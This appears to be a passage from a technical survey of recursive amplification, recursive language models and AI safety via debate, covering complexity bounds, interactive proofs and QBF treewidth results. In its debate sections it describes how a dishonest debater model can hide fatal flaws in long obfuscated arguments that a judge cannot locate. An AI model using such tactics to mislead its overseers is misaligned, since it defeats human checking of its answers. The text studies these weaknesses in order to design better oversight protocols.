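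The same strategy works for two related ways of training a model. In approval-based amplification, the human scores the model's answer instead of giving an answer for the model to copy. In recursive reward modelling, a second model learns to predict the human's scores, and the first model learns to get high scores. If the score measures how close the model's answer is to the one the human would give with the model's help, both methods reward exactly the answers that imitation would produce.

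### Why the dense connections do no harm

The history of a Turing machine can be laid out as a large grid, with one row for each step and one column for each cell of the tape. A cell's contents after a step depend only on what was in and around it one step earlier. A large grid has high treewidth even though each cell has so few neighbours, so Hubinger's use of this grid does not make the width account apply. Agents that treated every cell as an unknown and exchanged tables of possible values would need enormous tables.

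The agents don't need tables because the machine's first row is known and its rules then fix every later row. In a constraint problem, an agent doesn't know which value of a shared variable will work for the other side, so it has to report on every possible value. In a calculation, each cell has a single correct value after each step, and an agent can return that value without considering any others. The agents need only enough context to hold the few facts that one step depends on, however many variables the original problem links together.

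This is also why the proofs work for every problem in a class. The agents need a machine that solves the problem and the machine's table of rules. They don't need to understand the problem or look for a clever place to split it.

### Pointers remove the limit on the tape

Strong HCH can return to the simpler method of passing on the tape, because its agents can pass pointers to a tape of any length. In Hubinger's proof, one pointer represents the tape to the left of the head and another represents the tape to the right. Each pointer leads to a list containing the cell nearest the head and a pointer to the rest. An agent opens the one cell it needs, applies a rule, and passes on the adjusted pointers, so the effort doesn't depend on the tape's length.

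The PSPACE proof needed a polynomial tape only so that people could copy it. Without that limit, the agents can simulate any machine that eventually halts, however much time and memory it uses. Strong HCH can therefore solve every problem in R, the class of decidable problems, which are yes-or-no problems that some computer program always answers correctly. If an ordinary computer can simulate each agent, no tree that terminates can solve problems outside R, because the computer could run the whole tree.

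Besides its Turing-machine argument, Ought suggests that the agents could act as an interpreter for a simple version of the programming language Scheme. They would evaluate a program's expressions rather than move a head along a tape. This is closer to how people write programs, but it gives the tree no extra power.

### What the proofs assume

Hubinger's polynomial-time human can consult the model whenever he likes. The model's work in replying doesn't count towards the human's time, so he only has to write each question and read the answer. His share of the work is therefore small even when the whole calculation takes exponentially long. Some readers found this confusing at first, since an agent who had to answer his subquestions himself would not finish in polynomial time.

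The model has to be optimal, which in imitative amplification means that it answers every question exactly as the human would with its help. For a machine that runs for 2^100 steps, this includes questions about individual steps whose numbers are a hundred binary digits long. If we know the model is optimal, we can trust its final answer, but the human couldn't check it. Hubinger describes the proofs as "something like analogies" for how powerful the proposals are in theory. They don't establish whether real agents come close to meeting the assumptions.

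All of his results are lower bounds. They show that weak HCH can solve at least the problems in EXP, but leave open whether a better strategy would let it solve more. An upper bound has to cover every possible strategy, so it can't be proved by following one machine step by step.

### The theorems on recursive language models

Yang and colleagues prove bounds in both directions for language models that call fresh copies of themselves. Their results depend on S, the longest active context, which has to be at least as long as the input, and on how deep the calls may go:

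| Depth of calls | What the model can solve with context of about S | If S is polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no subcalls) | everything that takes time S, and nothing that needs more than about S² | P |
| A fixed limit of 2 or more | everything that needs memory S | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | everything that takes time 2^O(S) | EXP |

Here 2^O(S) means 2 raised to some constant multiple of S. For both fixed and unlimited depth, the upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors in S, so the table gives the most that any strategy could achieve, and some strategy achieves it. The upper bounds assume that the model itself isn't too powerful, which matters below.

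Without subcalls, the model writes all its reasoning in one context and never erases any of it, so the length of the context limits how many steps it can take. With polynomial context, it can take polynomially many steps and solve the problems in P.

With a fixed limit on depth, the number of steps is no longer the obstacle. The proof needs only two agents at a time. An inner agent simulates a Turing machine, adding each step to its context. When the record gets too long, the agent returns a new question containing a compact description of the tape, state and head position. An outer agent only sends that question to a fresh inner agent, which continues the simulation. The outer agent's context doesn't fill up because, in the basic model, a question disappears from the parent's context once it is sent.

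A single model that periodically summarises its notes and deletes the originals runs Hubinger's tape-passing chain as a loop, and can solve the same problems. This works because the waiting agents in the chain only pass the final answer back, so they aren't needed once they have asked their question. Yang and colleagues prove that no method of managing a single context can do better, so one level of subagents adds nothing in principle to good note-taking.

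Unlimited depth adds something new because agents retain information while they wait. Yang and colleagues' first proof resembles Hubinger's EXP construction, except that the agents refer to cells by their fixed positions on the tape instead of their distances from the head. Separate functions return the machine's state, the head's position, and the contents of a given cell at time t.

To find what the toy machine's first cell contains at time 2, an agent asks where the head was at time 1. The head was on the second cell, so the first cell can't have changed, and the agent asks what that cell contained at time 1. The agent answering that question learns that the head was on the first cell at time 0. It looks up what the machine wrote there and returns 0.

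Each of these agents holds the input, a time, a position and a few replies. To follow a machine for T steps, an agent needs context for the n tokens of input plus a number of tokens proportional to log T. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the machine runs for 2^100 steps, the extra context holds a few numbers of about 100 binary digits each. But the chain of waiting agents may be as long as the machine's running time, and each agent keeps its own few facts, so together they can store exponentially more than any one of them. The tree's total size can be larger still if nobody stores the answers to repeated questions.

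The second proof is closer to the QBF recursion. It uses an alternating Turing machine, which has two possible next moves at each step. In some states the machine accepts if either move leads to acceptance, and in others only if both do. An agent receives a description of the machine at one step, asks about both possible next steps, and combines the replies with "or" or "and". The QBF recursion has one round per variable, so its depth is polynomial when there are polynomially many variables. The alternating machine can keep overwriting its tape, so it can run for exponentially many steps on a polynomial-length tape. This extra depth takes the same kind of recursion from PSPACE to EXP.

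The agents in both proofs are much weaker than Hubinger's human. An agent only has to recognise the type of question it has received, subtract one from a number, look up a rule and write out a call or an answer. Yang and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed size (the kind of neural network behind most language models) can do all of this, provided its arithmetic precision grows slowly with the context. Almost all of the computational power in these theorems therefore comes from the recursion. The theorems show that suitable networks exist. Whether training would find one has to be tested by experiments, such as those Yang and colleagues ran on logic puzzles and Go.

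### Why text-only recursion stops at EXP

The upper bound comes from counting the texts that could fit in an agent's context. If questions are no longer than L symbols, there are at most 2^O(L) possible questions. For example, with a two-symbol alphabet and L = 20, there are about two million. A tree might contain far more calls, but they can include only about two million different questions.

An ordinary computer can answer all of them by filling in a table, which Yang and colleagues use to prove their bound:

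1. Give every possible question a row in the table, with the answer left blank.
2. Go through the questions, running an agent on each. When the agent asks a subquestion, look up the answer in the table as it stood at the start of the round.
3. If the agent finishes without needing a blank answer, write down what it returned.
4. Repeat until a whole round adds nothing new.

The first round fills in answers to the questions that an agent can answer without help. The second fills in answers that depend only on those from the first, and so on. An answer never changes once it is in the table, so there can't be more rounds than rows. Each run takes at most 2^O(L) time, because an agent with L symbols of working space would otherwise return to an earlier state and never finish. The total time is at most the number of rounds times the number of rows times the time for each run, which is still 2^O(L).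 If L is polynomial in n, filling the table takes exponential time, so every problem the tree can solve is in EXP.

The table also picks out one solution to the circular definition of HCH, because it contains only answers that agents can build up from questions they can answer without help. If a question's chain of subquestions never ends, its entry stays blank. The table therefore excludes any answer that holds only because every copy returns it, like the "universal answer" that one of Christiano's readers imagined.

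The theorem is about recursive systems of language models, but the argument also applies to weak HCH if the human takes polynomial time and one polynomial limit on text applies to the whole tree. Hubinger's proof gives EXP as a lower bound and the table gives it as an upper bound, so under these conditions weak HCH can solve exactly the problems in EXP.

That single limit on text is essential. If each agent could instead work for a time polynomial in the length of the question it received, it could add a cell to the tape and pass on a slightly longer question, giving the next agent slightly more time. Over a long enough chain, the tape could grow to any length, and even plain-text agents could solve every decidable problem. Hubinger measures everything against the length of the original question, and in his EXP construction for market making, the human returns an empty answer to any input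 too long to read.

The same bound applies to other designs. Yang and colleagues allow a system to have several models, tools and controlling programs that call one another. In one of their examples, a prover proposes a proof and a verifier checks it. If the proof is incomplete, the verifier lists the remaining goals and calls the prover on each. Such a system may work much better in practice, but with the same limit on each agent's context, it can't solve a larger class of problems unless one of its models or tools can itself solve problems beyond the bound. For example, a tool that could decide the halting problem would let the agents decide it too.

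Pointers get past the ceiling because they let the same question text have different meanings. "What comes after #1?" is always the same short text, but #1 can stand for any of infinitely many lists, each with its own answer. A table with one row for each text could not hold all of those answers.

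## Interactive proofs and debate: checking one path of the tree

A tree of agents that decides a 20-variable QBF has more than a million agents on its bottom level, and all of them may have to work before the root can answer. Checking a claimed answer can take far less work. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how much less, and alignment researchers have borrowed their results for a training method called debate, in which a human follows one path from the root to the bottom.

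### A debate about a formula

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI models argue in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program to work out what a debate can decide. Suppose Alice claims that a quantified Boolean formula with 20 variables is true and Bob claims that it is false. They take the variables in order, with Alice choosing a value for each variable under "there exists" and Bob choosing a value for each variable under "for all". After 20 moves, the judge evaluates the formula once with the chosen values, and Alice wins if it is true.

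If the QBF is true, Alice always has a move that keeps the remaining formula true, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob always has a move that keeps it false. Each move discards half of the remaining tree, so 20 moves narrow 2^20 possible endings to one. Since QBF is PSPACE-complete, a debate with polynomially many moves can settle any problem in PSPACE. Complexity theorists write this as DEBATE = PSPACE.

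The judge can infer from a single path whether the whole formula is true only if both players make the best possible moves. For example, "for every x there exists a y that differs from x" is true, but if Bob sets x to true and Alice also sets y to true, the judge sees a false formula and Bob wins. To be sure of a good opening move, a player may have to solve the 19-variable formulas that result from the two possible moves, which is as much work as solving the original. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

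Debate also works on calculations that don't resemble a formula. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26, with 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob objects to the upper half, which contains only 10. Alice has to split her 11 between 51 to 75 and 76 to 100, and Bob again picks the half in which she is lying. After at most seven splits they disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

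Halving can also shorten the long chain of agents in Hubinger's PSPACE proof. If Alice and Bob disagree about a machine's tape after 2^100 steps, Alice describes the tape at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the run contains an error. After a hundred rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check against the machine's table of rules. But Alice can't describe the halfway tape unless she has simulated 2^99 steps or found a shortcut. The method also fails on simulations with random steps, because a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable.

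### One prover and a lot of algebra

Debate needs two competing models, but an interactive proof needs only one untrusted prover and a verifier. The verifier has little computing power, but it can choose its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. A truthful prover must be able to convince the verifier, and a lying one must have only a small chance of doing so. IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can settle this way.

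Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented a method called the sum-check protocol around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. The protocol checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The formula "(x and y) or z" is small enough to work through. If true is 1 and false is 0, "and" becomes multiplication and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which gives

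g(x, y, z) = xy + z − xyz.

Adding up g over all eight combinations gives the number of combinations that make the formula true, which is five. Both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 5. It adds up g over y and z, leaves x as an unknown, and sends the result, 2 + x. The verifier checks that x = 0 and x = 1 give 2 + 3 = 5. It then picks a random value for x, say 4, which makes the polynomial 6.
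2. With x set to 4, the prover adds up g over z and sends 1 + 4y. The verifier checks that 1 + 5 = 6, picks y = 9 and gets 37.
3. With x and y set, the prover sends 36 − 35z. The verifier checks that 36 + 1 = 37, picks z = 2 and gets −34, which is 67 modulo 101.
4. The verifier works out g(4, 9, 2) for itself. It is 36 + 2 − 72 = −34, which matches, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. It can't send 2 + x, because the verifier's check would give 5. It could send 2 + 2x, which gives 2 + 4 = 6. But two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and these meet at x = 0. When the verifier picks x = 4, the false line gives 10 and the true one gives 6, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum. It has one chance in 101 of a lucky escape in each round, so it gets away with the lie at most 3/101 of the time, or about 3%.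 For v variables, a polynomial of degree at most d in each, and a prime p, the limit is

vd / p.

A prime with twenty digits would bring the risk in this example below one in a billion billion.

With 20 variables, the verifier goes through 20 rounds and evaluates the polynomial once, while the prover in general adds up about a million terms. The verifier needs no tree decomposition, however densely the variables are linked. For QBFs, the prover and verifier treat "for all" as a product and "there exists" as a repeated "or", with extra steps to keep the degree low.

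### Why a human judge breaks the algebra

The verifier could finish by evaluating a formula at x = 4, even though 4 is neither true nor false, because the formula can be rewritten as a polynomial. If part of the calculation is a lawyer's opinion on whether a contract clause is fair, we can ask her about any real clause, but we have no polynomial for her judgement, so we can't evaluate it at x = 4.

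Complexity theorists model this kind of judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone can consult the same oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not relativise. DEBATE = PSPACE does, because the debaters only set variables to true or false, which leaves the judge with an ordinary question that the oracle can answer.

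The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has argued that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) take up this claim in *How to Avoid Debate* and ask whether a single prover could be enough. They are uneasy about debate because it assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. A single prover can't be enough in general, because if a computation queries an unpredictable oracle many times and its result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check all of them.

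They found protocols for two easier cases. In one, the oracle itself is a polynomial of low degree, so the algebra works again. In the other, the calculation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check a number of answers proportional to 1/ε, however long the calculation is, provided a lying prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues argue that calculations based on human judgement ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes.

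### How little the judge has to read

Even a short debate might be more than a judge wants to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the input and the debaters' messages a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

Their method has the debaters do the judge's computation. Suppose the judge's procedure for deciding a finished debate is a circuit of m gates, each an "and" or an "or". Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes about log₂ m bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate whose judge needs a number of gates polynomial in the input's length, so the number of bits the judge reads grows only as fast as the logarithm of that length.

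No method can do much better, because if the right answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem", but this is the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20. If the judge's circuit has a trillion gates, the method requires the judge to read about 43 bits. That is still very little, but Alice has to write down a trillion values and Bob has to find the wrong one.

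The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know the judge's circuit. Nobody has a circuit for a human judge, and the paper leaves open whether so few bits are enough when the debaters are limited or the judge is opaque.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and this mattered in practice. In 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano had already extended debate beyond PSPACE with cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know which branch the debate has taken. An opponent who makes up answers along the way will contradict itself. With this rule, debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems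 whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that can be checked in exponential time. NEXP contains EXP, the limit for weak HCH.

The experiments showed that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that the number is composite, so one of the two claims must be false, but saying which would be a step towards factoring it.

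The honest debater's proof is also long, and the dishonest debater can reply that it contains an error somewhere. From both sides, the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who insists that it is wrong but can't say where. If one step in a thousand is false, checking a random step has a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. The physics arguments were harder to deal with. The dishonest debater builds one by picking a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, arguing for it, and repeating the process. Either at least one of these claims is true and easy to defend, or the argument accumulates so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

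Honest arguments weren't noticeably simpler than dishonest ones. Two of the honest trees had around 30 nodes before they were half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom of a tree to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial work can establish conclusions no harder than those in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness and is far below NEXP. They add that if the judge has time to check every step, debate is unnecessary, because a debater can write out the whole proof and a model trained to imitate a human can check it.

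Problems of this kind are still obstacles to the serious use of debate. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before it can help show that an AI system is aligned.

### What an honest debater can afford

One reply is to restrict debate to arguments that the honest side can check. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited time. The debaters argue about a calculation in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules or by asking a human. The honest debater can run the same calculation and find where the dishonest one's version goes wrong. The judge asks a human about only one step.

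For a calculation that takes T steps and uses S cells of memory, the debaters' work is at most proportional to T log T, the judge's work is at most proportional to S log T, and the number of questions to a human stays constant. A person could therefore judge a debate over a long legal contract after reading only a few sentences. But one of the models must be able to write out its full reasoning in steps that a patient human could check. If it reached its conclusion by intuition, or if the full argument would be too long to write, the theorem doesn't help.

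The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for these longer arguments. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that even she can't find it, she doesn't know which of Bob's estimates to challenge.

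This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A proof that depends on 1,000 independent lemmas is not stable. If Bob is 99.9% sure of each lemma, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. If he is 99.99% sure, it is 90%. Few human judges could tell those two levels of confidence apart.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a direct measure of how fragile an argument is. Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because most of the 99 papers on it support it, and she names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and catch her more than a quarter of the time. But if she names only 50, a single wrong one overturns the majority, and a random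 check might find it only one time in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

In general, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The argument's sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the 66-paper case and 50 in the 50-paper case. If Bob uses weights that reach this minimum and picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

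When each subclaim splits again, the chance of following a lie down all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels, 99 subclaims at each split and a sensitivity ρ = 4, about 450 debates would catch a lie 99.9% of the time, while a full check would cover 970,299 claims at the bottom.

The protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. It works on each individual question, while the earlier protocol works only on average. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, whereas Bob's winning strategy in the earlier protocol may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues also prove that if the judge is a black box and the questions at the bottom are all different, no protocol can use far fewer than ρ^d questions. Checking fragile arguments therefore takes many questions in any debate that treats human judgement as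 a black box.

Sensitivity and treewidth measure different things, so a problem that is easy to split up can be hard to spot-check, and vice versa. The claim that 60 decisions in a row satisfy all 59 constraints between neighbours has a variable graph of treewidth 1, but its sensitivity is 59 because a single broken constraint makes it false. A majority vote over the 99 papers puts them all into one constraint, which gives a treewidth of 98, but its sensitivity can still be below 4.

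### From running the tree to knowing the way

Beth Barnes described the difference between amplification and debate on the podcast AXRP (2021). In amplification, one model learns to imitate the whole tree, whereas in debate, two models each propose an answer, such as a holiday destination, and criticise the other's proposal.

In complexity theory, amplification and debate correspond to two definitions of PSPACE, the first as recursion of polynomial depth and the second as games of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues therefore expect them to have similar power. But a debate can be much shallower. Suppose the task is to find the best of 1,000 destinations, and a person can compare any two. A tree of pairwise comparisons needs about ten levels. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge chooses between them. Debate also doesn't rely on a person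 to find the right subquestions, because the opponent looks for the weak point.

Debate does not shorten the search for the best destination. Alice can be sure of winning only if she already knows which of the 1,000 is best, just as debaters over a 20-variable QBF can be sure of their moves only if they know which branches are true. Amplification does this work through calls to agents, while debate leaves it to the debaters' training and thinking. A model may learn shortcuts, as strong Go players do when they choose good moves without examining every possible game, but no theorem guarantees that a shortcut exists for every problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano expect obfuscated arguments to limit amplification as well, since it also relies on arguments too large for anyone to read in full.

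## Problems on which the two accounts disagree

Some problems are easy to solve even though their variable graphs are densely connected, which the width account would not lead us to expect. Others have very sparse graphs but are as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Parity equations: wide but easy

A parity equation states whether the number of true variables in some group is odd or even. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, and add modulo 2 so that 1 + 1 = 0, a small system might be:

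- a + b + c = 1
- a + b + d = 0
- a + c + d = 0
- b + c + d = 1

Any two of the four variables appear together in some equation, so the variable graph is complete and has treewidth 3. The message-passing method from the width account has to put all four variables in one bag and check 16 combinations of their values.

Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove variables, needs only a few steps. Adding the first equation to the second leaves c + d = 1. Adding the first to the third leaves b + d = 1, and adding the result to the fourth leaves c = 0, so d = 1, b = 0 and a = 1. With 100 fully linked variables and 100 equations, one bag has 2^100 combinations, while elimination takes about 100³, or a million, additions of single bits.

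Short equations don't guarantee low width either. Suppose each equation has only three variables, but the graph is so well connected that splitting it into two large parts requires removing a fixed fraction of its nodes. Every tree decomposition contains a bag whose removal leaves no piece with more than half of the nodes, so here that bag must contain a fixed fraction of the variables. The treewidth therefore grows in proportion to the number of variables, and message passing takes exponential time, while elimination still takes polynomial time.

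A chain of agents can carry out the elimination. Each agent uses one equation to remove one variable, passes the remaining equations to the next agent, and works out the variable it removed when the answer comes back. For 100 variables and 100 equations, the chain has about 100 agents, and no message is much longer than 10,000 bits.

The width method itself takes little computation if its agents stop listing every combination of values. A child that shares 30 variables with its parent may have to report on about a billion combinations. But when the child eliminates its private variables from a set of parity equations, the result is a set of parity equations in the shared variables. At most 30 of these, or a note that they contradict one another, convey everything in the list. The number of shared variables matters less here than how briefly an agent can describe the constraints among them.

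Some parity problems need even shorter messages. In one, we must select links in a connected network so that each node touches an odd or an even number of selected links, as specified for that node. Each selected link touches two nodes, so the counts at all the nodes add up to an even number. This makes the problem unsolvable if an odd number of nodes require an odd count. Otherwise, a solution exists. A tree of agents can determine whether there is a solution by having each agent return a single bit for whether the number of odd requirements in its part of the network is odd or even.

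Agents who compare only possible selections can easily miss the contradiction. In a triangle where node A requires an odd count and nodes B and C require even counts, we can satisfy any two nodes but never all three. Similarly, in a large, well-connected network, every small group of nodes can be satisfiable even though the whole network is not. The bounded-consistency algorithms have this weakness because they look at only a few variables at a time. Addition reveals the contradiction because it combines information from the whole network without recording the selections.

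### What the width account can still claim

The width account's necessity theorems cover only algorithms that must handle any constraints on a graph, so examples like a fast method for parity do not contradict them.

The difficulty of a high-treewidth problem depends on the kind of constraint it uses. For yes/no variables, Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that every fixed list of constraint types gives a problem that is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. Parity equations can be solved in polynomial time.

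*Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (2026) finds a similar dependence for problems where constraints carry costs. Its lower bounds depend on the size of a set of values within which the allowed constraints can penalise two variables for taking the same value.

Several of the width account's theorems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and this assumption now appears to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that, for any fixed clause length, count the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables in time

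2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which ETH ruled out. According to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* on Root.cz, the proof assistant Lean has verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result that is still enough to refute ETH. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT.

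If the refutation of ETH holds, Marx's lower bound and the one for Bayesian networks by Kwisthout and colleagues lose their premise. Grohe's theorem doesn't, because it assumes only FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has proved the reverse, so the new algorithms don't show that FPT = W[1].

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, works out which older lower bounds the assumption FPT ≠ W[1] can support. These include bounds for independent set and three-colouring on graphs of treewidth t. Under it, no algorithm can solve these problems in polynomial time multiplied by 2^h(t) if h(t) eventually falls below every fixed fraction of t and we can compute the point where it does so for each fraction. The running time of three-colouring therefore grows roughly exponentially with the treewidth, even though every edge carries the same simple constraint.

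In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. SH states that, for any fixed c below 1, no algorithm can decide every formula of length L in time 2^(L^c). They prove that SH is equivalent to a similar bound, in terms of the number of variables, for every problem on the hard side of Schaefer's classification.

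Freuder's algorithm solves a formula of treewidth k in time of about 2^k multiplied by a polynomial, so formulas that need nearly 2^n time must have a treewidth of nearly n. If SH is true, the hardest ordinary constraint problems all have high treewidth, although many problems with high treewidth are easy.

The refutation of ETH makes no difference for problems small enough for people or models to handle. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general three-part formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

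### Quantified formulas: narrow but hard

Albert Atserias and Sergi Oliva showed in 2014 that deciding QBFs remains PSPACE-complete even when the treewidth of the variable graph is below a fixed limit. This holds even for path-like graphs, whose small bags are arranged in a single line. Unless P = PSPACE, no tree with polynomially many agents, each doing polynomial work, can decide all of these formulas, even if each small bag is given to its own agent.

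This is because treewidth ignores the quantifiers and their order, as Ganian and Gründel (2026) explain in *Bilateral Treewidth for QBF*. The statements "for every x there exists a y that differs from x" and "there exists a y that differs from every x" have the same graph, a single edge between x and y, but only the first is true.

The order of the quantifiers also affects how much memoisation helps. In the earlier example, the quantifiers follow the order of the chain of 60 yes/no decisions. Once the QBF recursion has set the first 20 decisions without breaking a constraint, the rest of the formula depends only on decision 20. The recursion therefore has at most two distinct questions to answer at each level, or about 120 in total.

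If the quantifiers take the odd-numbered decisions first, the formula that remains after 30 moves can depend on all 30 values, and there are about a billion ways to set them. A cleverer method can still handle this chain by removing the even-numbered decisions before branching. Atserias and Oliva's result means no shortcut of this kind works on every narrow formula, unless P = PSPACE.

The messages between bags must also contain more information. In an ordinary constraint problem, a child can send a table of which values of the shared variables leave its side solvable. In a QBF, an opponent may move between the child's choices, so the child may have to send the set of tables its responses could produce. Another change of quantifier can turn this into a set of such sets. With k shared yes/no variables, a table has 2^k rows, so there are 2^(2^k) possible tables, and each further change can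 add another exponential.

Fichte, Hecher and Pfandler (2020), in *Lower Bounds for QBFs of Bounded Treewidth*, show that this growth is unavoidable in general. They start from an algorithm by Hubie Chen whose running time depends on the treewidth k and the number of quantifier blocks. A block is a run of variables that all have the same quantifier, so an ordinary SAT problem has one block. Ignoring constants in the exponent and a polynomial factor, the cost grows as follows:

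| Quantifier blocks | Time | Value when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^k | 4 |
| 2 | 2^(2^k) | 16 |
| 3 | 2^(2^(2^k)) | 65,536 |
| 4 | 2^(2^(2^(2^k))) | a number with 19,729 digits |

Fichte and colleagues prove that, assuming ETH, no algorithm can do much better than this for any number of blocks. Their proof converts a formula of treewidth k into an equivalent one whose treewidth is proportional to log k, but which has one more quantifier block. In outline, the new formula replaces the many variables in a bag with a short code that names one of them, and quantifies over the codes. A code of about 20 bits can name any one of a million variables.

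*d-QBF with Few Existential Variables Revisited* (Grigorjew and Lampis, 2026) describes a related way to replace a long list with a code. Ten new "there exists" variables are enough to express that at least one of 1,024 conditions holds, because a player can use them to name the condition. When a formula becomes narrower in this way, the difficulty moves from the graph into the quantifiers, where treewidth doesn't measure it.

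Losing ETH hardly weakens the bound for two or more blocks. Converting an ordinary SAT formula with n variables gives a two-block QBF whose treewidth is proportional to log n. An algorithm that substantially beat the two-block bound would solve the original formula in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the power of n in the exponent shrinks towards zero. SH rules this out, and the same reasoning works for more blocks. Brunner and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows directly from their hypothesis and the conversion. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026) adapts its own double-exponential bound similarly, noting that an algorithm that beat it would now yield a faster SAT algorithm than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

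These results matter for trees of agents because many questions alternate between "for all" and "there exists", such as whether there is a plan that works whatever a rival does. QBFs can express problems in planning and software verification. A plan might have few links between its parts and still be very hard to evaluate.

The QBF recursion from the computation account works the same way on narrow and wide formulas, but it may need exponentially many calls even when the graph is very narrow.

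### Which restrictions make QBFs easier?

One way to repair the width account is to use a stricter measure of the graph. In *Structure-Aware Lower Bounds and Broadening the Horizon of Tractability for QBF*, Fichte, Ganian and colleagues (2023) report that a small vertex cover is enough to make QBF tractable. A vertex cover is a set of variables that includes at least one end of every edge, so when it is small, every interaction involves one of a few variables. Their algorithm's running time is double-exponential in the size of the cover but only polynomial in the length of the formula.

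Other strict measures, such as the number of variables we would have to delete to leave a graph without cycles, fail once the representation changes slightly. Fichte, Ganian and colleagues show that if a formula may include one clause that the graph leaves out, the cost can again grow as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the number of quantifier blocks.

Grigorjew and Lampis bound the running time using the number of "there exists" variables, k, instead of the structure of the graph. If every clause is short, the time is polynomial in the length of the formula but double-exponential in k. With k = 5, 2^(2^k) is about four billion. When all the "for all" variables come before all the "there exists" variables, the time grows much more slowly with k, at about k^(k²) for three-part clauses, ignoring constants in the exponent.

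Bilateral treewidth keeps the idea of small bags but also accounts for the order of moves. Earlier measures used one of two methods, each of which handles formulas that the other can't. The first method starts from the last variables in the quantifier order and eliminates them by combining clauses, which requires the decomposition to drop variables in roughly the reverse of that order. The second method starts from the first variables and branches over the ways a player could respond, which requires each variable to stay in the bags until every variable it depends on has appeared.

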